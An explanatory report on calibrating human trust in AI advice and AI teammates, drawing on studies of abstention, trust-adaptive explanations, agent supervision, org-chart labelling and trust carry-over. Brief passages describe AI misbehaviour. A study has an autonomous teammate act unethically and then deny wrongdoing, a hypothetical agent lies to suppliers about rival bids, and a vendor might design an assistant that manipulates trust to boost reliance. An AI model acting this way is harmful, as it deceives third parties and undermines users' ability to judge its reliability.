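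Participants learned from the disclosure that the AI was fragile, but not which of their 15 predictions were affected. Ruth's knowledge that the assistant misreads bad scans is more useful, because she can recognise a bad scan. The experiment also recorded ratings instead of decisions, so it is unclear whether the warning would have changed what anyone did about a suspicious mark.

### Declining to answer

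An AI that can detect when it is likely to be wrong could withhold its advice in those cases, which researchers call abstention. Suppose the assistant abstains on 20 of Ruth's 100 clauses, including 12 of the 20 it would have got wrong. It is right on 72 of the other 80, or 90%. If Ruth accepts those answers and gets 12 of the 20 unassessed clauses right herself, she ends up with 84 correct, compared with 80 if the assistant had assessed every clause and she had accepted all its answers, and she doesn't have to spot any of its errors.

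The benefit of AI abstention disappears if people become less willing to take the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens. The study analysed data from 455 people who each made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and then chose again. One group's AI advised every time. The other group learned that their AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the first six decisions it displayed "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

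The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 people who rated themselves highest, acceptance was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% with the AI that sometimes abstained. Among everyone else it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy before seeing advice didn't explain the pattern, so it seems to have depended on how expert they felt.

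Abstention seems to have kept confident users from losing interest in the AI's advice. Wolczynski and colleagues compared two groups of self-rated experts, looking only at decisions where the experts' first answer was wrong. The groups initially accepted advice at similar rates, 57% and 61%. Later, acceptance fell to 41% with constant advice but was 67% with the AI that abstained. These figures come from only 182 responses.

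Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental burden. Self-rated experts did report less burden with the abstaining AI (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that this raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of about 15, so most of the effect is still unexplained. Another possible explanation is that the AI that always gave advice sometimes told people to swap one good option for another, which may have annoyed those who felt they knew the subject. The researchers found that the number of disagreements didn't predict later acceptance, but they could check this only within part of a small group.

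The bigger limitation is that every recommendation in the experiment was sound, so accepting more of them could only help. The study therefore can't show whether abstention makes people trust the remaining answers too much. The researchers also chose at random which decisions got no advice, whereas a real system would try to withhold its worst answers. Users might reasonably conclude that any answer it does give is safe, but 8 of the 80 answers Ruth's assistant still gives would be wrong.

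### Deciding before seeing the advice

The best-known test of these measures is *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They used the name "cognitive forcing" because the measures interrupt the habit of accepting an answer at a glance. In one version, people must commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as in the first step of the judge–advisor set-up. According to Ventura and colleagues, the study found that the measures reduced over-reliance even when explanations were available. The measures also required more effort, according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

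Someone who has already formed a view notices when the AI disagrees, and can compare its answer with her own reasons. She may also defend that view against good advice, as Ruth did on 8 of her 100 clauses.

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decided before they saw the advice, so researchers were usually testing an explanation or a confidence score on people who had already thought about the problem. In ordinary use, the chatbot's answer normally comes first, and the same explanation could have a different effect on readers who have no view of their own to compare it with.

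### Adjusting to the user's trust

Most measures treat suspicious and credulous users alike. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried changing the display to suit how much the user currently trusts the AI. When trust is low, the AI gives reasons for its advice so the user doesn't dismiss it too quickly. When trust is high, it gives reasons why the advice might be wrong.

Participants worked through 30 problems. For each, they answered, saw the AI's advice and its confidence score, answered again and learned the correct answer. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, which was right on 71% of problems, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence. Each group had 30 people, except the groups of doctors, which had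 20.

Before changing anything, Srinivasan and Thomason confirmed that trust predicted mistakes. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

Supporting explanations at moments of low trust cut under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. Counter-explanations at moments of high trust cut over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing either kind all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate, perhaps because they also saw persuasive reasons for wrong diagnoses.

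Srinivasan and Thomason added the over-reliance rate to the under-reliance rate to check whether reliance had only shifted up or down overall. The sum falls only when the gap between the rates of following right and wrong advice widens. It would be 80% in each of the first three rows of Ruth's table and 50% in the last. In a test with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, the sum at moments of low or high trust was 83.5% without adjustment and 68.2% with it, so the gap grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. Accuracy at those moments rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

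This is better evidence of a real gain than the used-car experiment, but the groups were small. The comparison also covers only moments when trust was very low or very high. The adjustments may have changed who reached those moments, so the two sets of people may have differed in more than what they saw.

A forced ten-second wait before the final answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low, and the message was untrue because the AI did no extra reasoning.

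The method responds to how high trust is, regardless of whether it is deserved. If Ruth rates her trust at 10 out of 10 for an assistant that is right 99% of the time, counter-arguments will mostly push her away from good answers. Srinivasan and Thomason recognise this and propose comparing trust with the AI's real ability. That would require knowing both the ability and the user's trust, without asking about trust after every question. They tried to infer trust from the record of each session, including how often the AI had recently been right. Their best estimate correlated at 0.51 with the trust people reported, and no method was good at identifying moments of low or high trust.

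A vendor could also use only the half of the method that raises trust. An assistant that argues harder whenever a customer doubts it, but stays quiet when she trusts it too much, would increase reliance on the product whatever its quality. Srinivasan and Thomason oppose using the technique to manipulate people and want users to know when an AI is modelling their trust.

### A running trust gauge

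Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to compare the user's trust with the system's trustworthiness during a conversation. It keeps two scores between 0 and 1. The human score depends on whether the user accepts each answer, which counts for about 85%, and how she rates it. The machine score comes from evidence about the system, such as a flaw or a correction. If the human score is higher than the machine score by more than a set threshold, the chatbot treats the user as over-trusting and tells her to verify the output. If the human score is lower by more than the threshold, the chatbot tells her that the system generally performs well.

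Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. In one legal session, a hidden operator added a flaw to the chatbot's answer. The machine score fell to 0.49 while the human score stayed at 0.88, a gap of 0.38, far above the threshold of 0.06. The participant then rated the flawed answer, and the human score dropped to 0.65. Part of the gap arose only because the operator recorded the flaw before the participant had seen it.

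The written warning had little effect. When it appeared alone to someone classed as over-trusting, the human score didn't change on 21 of 26 occasions. Correcting the answer narrowed the gap in all 6 such cases. But the scoring nearly guaranteed this, because it counts a correction as evidence in the machine's favour, so the gap could close without the participant noticing anything.

The starting point was misleading too. Ding and colleagues set the machine score at 0.925, the model's result on a general knowledge test, while participants' first scores averaged 0.658. The chatbot therefore classed everyone as under-trusting before it had answered a question. This classification had no good basis, since a general test reveals little about how well a model can assess a particular employment dispute. The thresholds also didn't work as intended, as the legal tasks had the strictest one but produced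 the fewest alerts.

Ding and colleagues present the chatbot as a way to find such design faults and don't claim to have proved that it calibrates anyone's trust. The operator assigned the evidence behind the machine score and also chose when to intervene, so the trial can't separate the effect of an intervention from the reasons for making it. It does show how much a trust gauge depends on someone measuring how well the system performs the specific task.

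### Practice and feedback

In principle, people could learn when to rely on an AI by practising on cases with known answers. Feedback after each case would show Ruth that the assistant was good at finding missing clauses but poor at handling penalties, and she would remember this when no answers were available. This would work only if the practice cases resembled the real ones and the model didn't change in the meantime.

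The experiments in *Adjust for Trust* suggest that feedback alone isn't enough to calibrate reliance. Participants learned the correct answer after every problem, but they still accepted more wrong advice when their trust was high and rejected more right advice when it was low. They may have given the last few results too much weight. However, every group received feedback, so participants might have done even worse without it.

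Users can also give feedback to the system by correcting its mistakes. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, studied how making corrections affects the user. In the first of three experiments, participants reviewed a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some only marked its answers right or wrong, while others also moved the boxes to where they belonged. Those who moved the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. Whether they believed it was learning from them made no difference.

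The other two experiments used a more subjective task, choosing which words best showed the topic of a text. Making corrections did not lower trust in this task. Participants thought the system was improving, whereas those in the photograph task thought it was getting worse, though its accuracy stayed constant in both.

A firm that asks Ruth to correct every faulty clause might therefore lead her to underrate the assistant. Each correction takes time and attention, while the answers she accepts pass quickly. Showing her a running count of right and wrong answers might offset this. Taking the corrections away could put some users off altogether, since Honeycutt and colleagues also cite research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect system if they could correct it.

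### Supervising an agent

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out through a series of actions, such as searching for flights and paying for one. The person can review the plan, approve each action or inspect the result, rather than judging a single piece of advice.

Approving every action is less safe than it sounds. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to complete a purchase for Ruth and gets each step right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 55% of purchases will contain at least one error. But about 98 of every 100 approval requests will be for correct steps, so Ruth will learn that clicking "approve" is almost always right. People find rare errors like these the hardest to catch, and here they are spread over a long sequence of small decisions.

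In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether involving people more closely would help them calibrate their trust. They gave 248 participants six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, including paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. An agent running on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest only watched. The researchers then asked participants whether they trusted the plan and the outcome.

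Participants were very poor at telling the three good plans from the three flawed ones. On average, those who only watched trusted 87% of the good plans and 86% of the flawed ones, and those who could edit the plans were no better calibrated. Each group was right almost exactly 50% of the time, which is what someone would have achieved by trusting every plan.

When participants edited the agent's work, they fixed some mistakes and introduced others. One task required two currency exchanges, but the agent's plan put both into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. It never completed the task without help, and with editing it succeeded in 10% to 13% of attempts. In another task, setting and changing an alarm, the original plan was perfect. The agent succeeded 95% of the time when participants could not change the plan or the actions, but 75% of the time when they could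 edit only the plan.

Approving actions helped most where the mistake was visible. In the Japan task, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants just watched, 6% of attempts succeeded, compared with 23% when they could step in at each action. Averaged over all six tasks, though, the groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56%, too close to tell apart. Taking part in the work also increased participants' mental load without improving their judgement of whether the outcome was right.

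GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current agent would be unlikely to fail at these tasks in the same way. The finding about people may hold for longer, because a stronger agent's flawed plans would probably look at least as plausible. The three tasks that He and colleagues classed as high-risk were also the three with flawed plans, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a flawed plan.

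Experience didn't seem to help either. Participants who reported more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had completed a task correctly (a correlation of −0.195). The correlation compares different people at one time, so it doesn't show that anyone's judgement declined with use. People who trust assistants readily may use them more.

He and colleagues recommend fitting the user's involvement to the task instead of asking for it everywhere. An agent should need Ruth's approval for a payment but not for a search that she can ignore, by the same reasoning that applied to which clauses she should check. With fewer requests, she would have more time for each and could again take a request as a sign that something was at stake. She would still have to recognise a wrong payment. To help her, the agent could show the amount, the recipient and the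 invoice side by side, which she can compare in seconds, instead of a plan that merely looks sensible.

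## What changes when the AI is treated as a teammate

So far, Ruth has used the assistant on her own. Suppose her firm now adds it to the purchasing team, names it Max, writes it a job description and puts it on the organisation chart. Max collects suppliers' bids and drafts a comparison, Omar negotiates with the two best bidders, and Ruth signs the contract. The software may be unchanged, but it is now an AI teammate, meaning an AI system that has a role in a group's work and that the organisation presents as a member of the group.

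### Who trusts whom

*Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2024) describes such a team as people and AI agents who share goals, have different roles and depend on each other's work. Of these, the dependence changes most for Ruth. If Max leaves a good bid out of the comparison, Omar will negotiate with the wrong suppliers and Ruth may sign a poor contract, even if she and Omar do their own jobs well. She never saw the bids, so she can't judge Max's work from the contract. She is also trusting Omar to have checked the comparison, and he may be relying on her to check it.

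Ulfert and colleagues propose a framework that distinguishes trust in an individual, trust in a pair, and trust in the whole team. A person's trust can differ across these levels. For example, Ruth might trust Omar and Max individually but doubt them as a pair, because Omar accepts everything Max produces. A team of three involves six one-way judgements of individuals and three pairs to assess, while a team of five involves 20 judgements and 10 pairs.

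The framework also treats AI agents as trusting as well as trusted. For example, an AI on a hospital team might have to estimate whether a nurse tired from a night shift can still do a task. Calling this estimate trust is odd if trust requires having something to lose. But the estimate would have practical effects, since an AI that underrated the nurse might give her work to somebody else.

Members' trust in the whole team counts as the team's trust only if they share it. If Omar rates his trust in the team at 5 out of 5 and Ruth rates hers at 1, the average of 3 describes neither of them. Researchers therefore check whether members agree before treating the average as the team's trust.

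Ulfert and colleagues propose what to measure when a team first forms, but there was little evidence to draw on. Their literature search found 186 articles, of which four dealt with mutual or team-wide trust, and only two of those were experiments. They also say that little is known about whether one member's distrust of an AI affects how far the others trust it, a question that matters for calibration. Ruth's opinion of Max is based on contracts she has checked, so Omar could learn something from it about how Max handles contracts but very little about how it handles bids. If every member takes confidence from the others, the whole team can trust Max to compare bids without anyone having tested it on that task.

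### Pairs and threes

*Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) describes two experiments that tested whether people trust a teammate less when they believe it is an AI. In one, 247 pairs of students designed a fitness app over text chat. In each pair, a designer and a software developer had to agree on six features for student users and six for users over 65, and each had information the other needed. In about half of the pairs, the researchers told the designer that the developer was an AI.

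In fact, students played all the developers, whichever label they had, and practised the same rules for writing like a chatbot, such as sticking to facts and avoiding emotion. The researchers used students because the AI of the time couldn't hold a natural enough conversation. This also kept the partner's ability much the same under both labels.

Georganta and Ulfert distinguished two kinds of trust in a teammate. *Cognitive trust* is confidence in the other's competence and reliability. *Affective trust* comes from emotional closeness and a belief that the other cares. Ruth could have plenty of cognitive trust in Max's arithmetic and still not want to tell it she is struggling with her workload.

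The other experiment added a marketing expert to make teams of three. About half of the 106 teams had one "AI" and two human members. The table shows how much the human members trusted the developer, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Developer called an AI | Developer called a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs: cognitive trust | 3.95 | 4.25 | 0.30 |
| Pairs: affective trust | 3.40 | 3.51 | 0.11 |
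| Threes: cognitive trust | 3.93 | 3.95 | 0.02 |
| Threes: affective trust | 3.21 | 3.44 | 0.23 |

Only the difference in cognitive trust between pairs was statistically significant. Designers paired with an "AI" also identified less with their team. In the teams of three, the label made no detectable difference to trust in the developer, trust in the team or identification with it. Nor did it detectably affect how well teams of either size did the task.

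Georganta and Ulfert suggest that a third member matters because someone whose only teammate is a machine finds it hard to think of the two of them as a group, and having another human there makes this easier. A simpler possibility is that a second person can confirm what the AI proposes, so each human depends less on her own opinion of it.

However, the researchers compared two separate experiments, one with pairs and one with threes, rather than assigning people at random to a team size. The experiment with threes had fewer than half as many teams and included students from a second university. The gap in affective trust was larger in the threes, but in both experiments it could have been due to chance. The evidence for an effect of team size is therefore mostly about cognitive trust.

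The measure of team trust also had a weakness, because people gave similar ratings whether or not they were in the same team. A person's team explained only about 11% of the variation in ratings, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With so little difference between teams, it would have been hard to find out from this experiment what makes team trust higher or lower.

In pairs, students who played the AI also trusted their human partner, the designer, less than students who played a human developer did. They rated the designer lower on competence, closeness and similarity to themselves. Doubts about what a machine can do can't explain these ratings, because the students were rating a person. Perhaps playing a machine made them feel less like part of a team, or the designers treated them more coldly.

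Georganta and Ulfert attribute the designers' lower trust to seeing the "AI" as less trustworthy, not as less similar to themselves. This explanation is fragile because the interval around the estimated effect barely excludes zero, and the simple correlation between having an "AI" partner and finding that partner trustworthy was 0.01.

The developer was a student with the same training and information in every pair, so the drop in cognitive trust was probably undeserved. It came from the label rather than from the developer's record. A real AI would have different strengths from a student, so a label that made people more cautious about it might improve their calibration.

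### When the AI behaves badly

In *Towards Ethical AI*, Schelble and colleagues (2022) studied how an autonomous teammate's unethical behaviour affects trust. Forty teams, each with two people and an autonomous teammate, carried out three simulated missions. On each mission, the teammate acted ethically or unethically and then apologised or denied having done wrong. People whose teammate acted unethically trusted both it and the team less, and neither apologies nor denials restored their trust. The unethical acts did not lower the teams' scores.

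We would expect this if integrity and ability are separate grounds for trust. It also means a firm can't rely on results to reveal the problem. If Max got better prices by lying to suppliers about rival bids, the purchasing team's figures would look excellent until a supplier found out.

A social misjudgement need not involve wrongdoing. For example, Max might send a supplier an accurate but blunt account of Omar's doubts about him. We expect this to harm affective trust more than cognitive trust, but there is little direct evidence. The fitness app experiments were unlikely to show this effect because the rules about sticking to facts and avoiding emotion removed most of the chances to offend anyone.

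AI can also change how far people trust each other. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a study by Samuel Meyers and colleagues in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI but were not judging the quality of the work. Employees who hadn't used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had.

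Some of that drop may be sensible, since a supervisor can't tell how carefully the employee checked the AI's output. But it punishes careful and careless users equally. It also gives Omar a reason to hide how much of his work Max did, which would make it harder for Ruth to decide what to check.

An AI can also damage trust in a colleague by doing its job well. In the ultrasound experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants trusted the technician less after an error, even when the AI had caught it. Merely having an AI on the team seems to matter less. In the teams of three, Georganta and Ulfert found no sign that the AI's presence reduced trust between the two human members.

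### An AI on the organisation chart

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether calling an AI an employee changes how carefully people check its work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, mostly in the US. Of all those surveyed, 31% said their leaders described AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow.

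About a week later, the managers received five documents containing deliberate errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers saw budgets and the others saw job descriptions. Only the stated source of the documents varied between the three groups. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, another that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them, and the third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. The analysis covers 813 managers.

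The main measure of checking is the *F1 score*, which combines recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of the errors that a manager finds, and *precision* is the share of her flags that mark real errors. If Ruth flags 10 passages in documents with 20 errors, and 7 of her flags are right, her recall is 0.35 and her precision is 0.70. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which comes to 0.47. Missing errors and flagging correct passages both lower the score.

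Managers could also ask for another review. When asking carried no penalty, nearly all of them did. Wiles and colleagues therefore offered a second version, in which managers who asked gained tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more. Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI and their organisation's leaders.

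| | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with "AI employee" | Agents on chart: AI tool | Agents on chart: change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Errors caught (recall) | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for a review at a possible cost | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility given to self | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
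| Responsibility given to the AI | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures. It did have an effect on managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation chart. Their F1 score fell by about 16%, and their requests for a further review rose by about 44%. They also assigned less responsibility to themselves and more to the AI. The human label did not produce the same decline, so the cause doesn't seem to be delegation to employees in general.

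Wiles and colleagues argue that calling an AI an employee matters only where the organisation has made the label believable. To someone whose firm has no AI employees, ALEX-3 is just a made-up name in a survey, but a manager who already works with an AI employee may slip into treating the draft as somebody else's work.

If the same 23% applied to the final sample, the subgroup had only about 190 managers, or around 60 for each label. The evidence that the label affected them differently from other managers is strong for requests for review, moderate for F1, and weak for responsibility. The researchers also did not randomly assign managers to firms with AI on the chart. The pattern did not reappear when they divided managers by firm size, by daily use of AI or by whether they worked in technology. But managers at firms with agents on the chart were more junior, and the paper does not report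 the same check for seniority.

The descriptions differed in more than the label. The manager had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more closely than a colleague of six months. The experiment can't separate the effects of the name, the place on the chart, the six months on the team and the suggestion that someone else wrote the draft.

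These managers were catching well under half of the errors, so asking for review was usually the right choice, although Wiles describes the increase in requests as managers passing the work on. By the researchers' measure, the AI-employee label made this subgroup about 17 percentage points more likely to ask for review when they needed help and not when they didn't.

The experiment did not include the second reviewer's work, which determines whether the extra reviews would make up for the weaker checking. Suppose that reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors. With the tool label, managers catch 37% themselves and half ask for a review, so the two stages together catch about 49%. With the AI-employee label, managers catch 30% but 72% ask for a review, so the total is again about 49%, though the firm would need 22 more reviews for every 100 managers. If the second reviewer also sees the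 AI employee's draft as somebody else's job and catches only 30%, that total drops to about 45%.

### How 18% became a general finding

Many people will know this experiment from simpler accounts of it. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, wrote that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. Fortune (2026) also reported that the group as a whole found fewer errors.

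The journalists did not invent this. A summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), an article by the paper's four authors and another colleague, gives the 18% next to a sample of "more than 1,200 managers" and doesn't mention the subgroup. The 1,200 figure also counts all the managers surveyed, not just the 813 whose reviews the paper analysed.

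The 18% figure is misleading because it applies a result for roughly a quarter of the managers to all of them. Across the whole sample, the share of errors caught fell from 41% by less than half a percentage point when the AI was labelled an employee. Among managers whose organisations had no AI agents on their organisation charts, the share was very slightly higher with that label. The 18% figure would lead a firm that has never listed an AI as staff to expect a loss that the experiment did not find among managers at such firms.

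The size of the effect depends on the measure and the version. The 16% in the March 2026 draft is a fall in F1, and the same draft implies a fall of about 19% in the share of errors caught. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* covers the July 2026 version and gives about 16%, for the subgroup only. In November, Heil (2026), in a blog post also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave 17% for what seems to be a later version. All of these describe the same pattern, so whether the figure is 16% or 18% matters much less than whom it applies to.

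Heil adds that the split by organisation chart was not the researchers' main preregistered comparison. The public part of their registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists the three labels and the outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. If researchers compare enough subgroups, some will differ by chance. The theory behind this split is sensible, but the result needs testing in a new experiment that deliberately recruits managers from such firms.

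### Tool or teammate

Supporters of treating an AI agent as a teammate argue that it needs a place in the team's work because it takes actions as well as answering questions. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership points out that an agent might take a wrong action, not just give a wrong answer as a chatbot might. It concludes that each agent needs a role and a defined scope of authority, as a human employee does. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, also recommends clear boundaries and regular evaluation, and expects these to reduce confusion about what the agent contributes.

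Part of their case is that treating the AI as a teammate improves coordination. If Max has a defined job, Omar knows who prepares the comparison, when it will be ready and what Max may not do without asking. A related benefit is shared awareness, meaning each member knows enough about the others' work to do her own. When a bid arrives late, for instance, Max should alert Omar before he starts to negotiate. The National Academies' report has a chapter on shared awareness.

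The critics' case is about accountability. A firm can retrain Omar, warn him or dismiss him, but none of these measures would mean anything for Max. Wiles and colleagues call the result an "accountability wedge", in which people blame the AI although only people and organisations can bear the consequences. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistakes that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Wiles told HCAMag that someone who called a spreadsheet Steve might eventually believe that Steve had made the mistake.

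Some of the critics' other claims go further than their evidence. Kropp and colleagues say a randomised experiment found that humanising AI can erode professional identity and trust, but in the March draft the support for this comes from the survey. Managers whose leaders called AI a teammate were more likely to say that the way their company talked about AI lowered their trust in how it would be used. Their firms may differ from the rest in many other ways. In the experiment, the label had no detectable effect on worries about job security. It also didn't make managers keener to adopt AI, but about 90% of them were already keen, which left little room for an increase.

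The two sides have also studied different things. In the organisation-chart experiment, each manager worked alone on finished documents. ALEX-3 could not answer a question, warn of a problem or take over a task, so the label could do harm but could not improve coordination. The supporters base their advice on experience with real agents, but they do not compare the same agent presented as a tool and as a teammate. Research on human teams links trust to better performance, but it can't show whether a team gains anything from calling its software a teammate.

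In practice, Fuller agrees with Wiles and colleagues on a good deal. Fuller wants humans to stay responsible for oversight, and Wiles and colleagues want every agent to have a human owner and important work to meet minimum standards of review. The firm could give Max a defined job, limits on what it may do and a duty to report late bids without giving it a human name or a place on the organization chart. The firm could then make Omar answerable for the comparison of bids.

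Putting that in writing may not be enough. ALEX-3 was described as reporting directly to the managers in the experiment, so they were already its supervisors, but those who were used to AI employees still checked its work less well. Omar has more reason to check Max's comparison if somebody traces missing bids back to him, but he also needs time to look for them.

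## How trust carries between tasks, systems, work and home

Ruth may already use the software behind Max to plan her holidays. If so, she has an opinion of it before she first uses it to compare bids, and that opinion affects how closely she checks its work. Carry-over is the effect that trust gained or lost in one task, system or setting has on trust in another. It can occur between tasks on the same system, as when good travel tips make Ruth more confident in the assistant's reading of a contract. It can occur between systems, as when her bank's useless chatbot makes her doubt the assistant at work. It can also occur between settings, if using an assistant at home changes how much she trusts it at the office.

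Experiments have tested whether trust carries over between tasks and between systems. Evidence on whether it carries over between work and home is more limited. Much of it comes from records of which accounts people use, and these don't show how much people trust the AI or whether their trust is calibrated.

### Three tasks, one assistant

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people start afresh each time they give an AI a new kind of task. In their experiment, 240 US adults used one simulated assistant to spot grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Everyone did ten problems of each type, 7,200 in total, and the researchers randomised the order of the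 tasks.

For each problem, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw both the correct answer and the AI's. They also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next problem right, including before the first problem of each new task. If they had judged the AI afresh on each task, their last estimate on one task would not have helped predict their first estimate on the next.

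People whose last estimate was 10 points higher began the next task about 3 points higher in the researchers' main analysis, and about 4 points higher in a simpler one. The lower figure is safer because only the main analysis makes some allowance for optimism about AI, which will tend to raise a person's estimates on every task even if nothing carries over.

The random order of the tasks provides better evidence that something carried over. The AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted people's starting expectations for the next, but it did not improve the prediction once the analysis included their opinion of the AI. So two people who saw equally accurate answers but formed different opinions of the AI would tend to start the next task with different expectations.

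Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating any carry-over between unrelated tasks as a departure from rational belief. If assistants that are good at travel also tend to be good at contracts, Ruth's experience with one task is evidence about the other. Suppose that, across many assistants, accuracy varies by the same amount on both tasks and has a correlation of 0.3. Then for every 10 points an assistant scores above average on travel, the best estimate of its accuracy on contracts rises by 3 points, which is about what participants did. Whether they were wrong depends on how strongly an AI's abilities are correlated across tasks.

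An AI's skill at one task may be weak evidence of its skill at another. Anthis, Cha and colleagues, in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, describe AI's abilities as a "jagged frontier" because it fails at some tasks that people find easy and succeeds at some that they find hard. A colleague who writes a clear legal opinion can probably also count the pages in a contract, but it is less safe to assume this of an AI.

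### Slow correction

Carry-over would do little harm if people quickly corrected their first estimate. To measure how quickly they did so, Biswas and colleagues asked participants before each task what they would think of the AI if its next answer was right, and if it was wrong. The replies show how firmly someone holds an opinion. For example, a person who starts at 60 and expects to move to 64 after a right answer or 54 after a wrong one behaves like the Beta–Binomial model with 9 earlier answers in its tally.

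After seeing the AI's real answers, participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the model predicted. The person in the example would rise by about 2 points after a right answer instead of 4. Since the prediction was based on participants' own replies, they reacted less to the AI's answers than they had expected to.

The true rate may be somewhat higher than half, because people's predictions of their future opinions are rough, and errors in them would make people's reactions look weaker than they were. Only 3,430 of the changes in opinion passed the strictest quality check, although looser checks gave almost the same result.

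These opinions affected how often people relied on the AI. The odds that someone would let the AI answer were about 21% higher when their estimate of it was 10 points higher, and about 14% lower when their confidence in themselves was 10 points higher. People who were generally more ready to trust automation gave the AI higher first estimates, as did people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly.

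The experiment took place in one sitting, with feedback after every problem, which people seldom get at work. The assistant's accuracy was also fixed at a different level for each task, so the effects of task and accuracy are hard to separate. In the grammar task, participants only had to say whether a sentence was correct, so an assistant that was right 30% of the time did worse than random guessing, and few people will encounter a current model that bad at grammar.

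### From good holidays to a penalty clause

Suppose Nadia joins Ruth's team after months of planning trips at home with the same assistant. Without that experience, she would have expected it to be right about penalty clauses 65% of the time. Her holidays went well, so she now expects its travel advice to be right 90% of the time, up from 70%. If 0.3 of that 20-point rise carries over, she will start out expecting it to be right about penalty clauses 71% of the time. At the higher rate of carry-over, that figure would be about 74%.

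The assistant judges only 55% of penalty clauses correctly. Even six points of extra trust can take a long time to lose. The table shows how many checked answers Nadia would need, on average, to bring her estimate within 5 points of the true figure if she gives her first belief as much weight as 10 past answers.

| Invented example | Starts at 65% | Starts at 71% |
|---|---|---|
| Updates as the model does | 10 answers | 22 answers |
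| Moves half as far after each answer | 31 answers | 95 answers |

Because of the good holidays, Nadia needs 12 more checked answers if she updates fully, and 64 more if she updates at half the rate. The second figure assumes that she keeps updating at that rate, which an experiment with ten problems per task can't confirm. Both figures assume that somebody tells her which answers were right. If the firm's lawyer checks one penalty clause a week, 95 answers will take nearly two years, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then.

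The same carry-over makes her estimate for missing clauses more accurate, since the assistant spots them 95% of the time. Starting at 71% instead of 65% makes her a little less likely to reject good advice. A general rise in trust helps where she was too doubtful, but it also misleads her on tasks where she was already too trusting, and she can't tell from the holidays which tasks those are.

The experiment's figures are weak evidence about Nadia, because its participants had seen ten answers a few minutes earlier, while she had received months of advice in another part of her life. Her trust might carry over more strongly than theirs because long experience has made her opinion firmer, or less strongly because a contract at the office feels so unlike a weekend in Lisbon. She also can't fully judge how good the travel advice was, since she knows she enjoyed the restaurant but not whether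 there was a better one nearby.

### When one system fails

If her bank's chatbot gives Nadia a wrong answer about a fee, she should infer little from that about a contract assistant from another company. People seem to infer more from such failures than they should. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on failures in public services. Its examples of real failures include a system in Arkansas that wrongly cut disabled people's hours of care and one in Michigan that wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud. Participants who learned that an algorithm had failed drew stronger conclusions about another algorithm than those who learned that an official had failed drew about another official.

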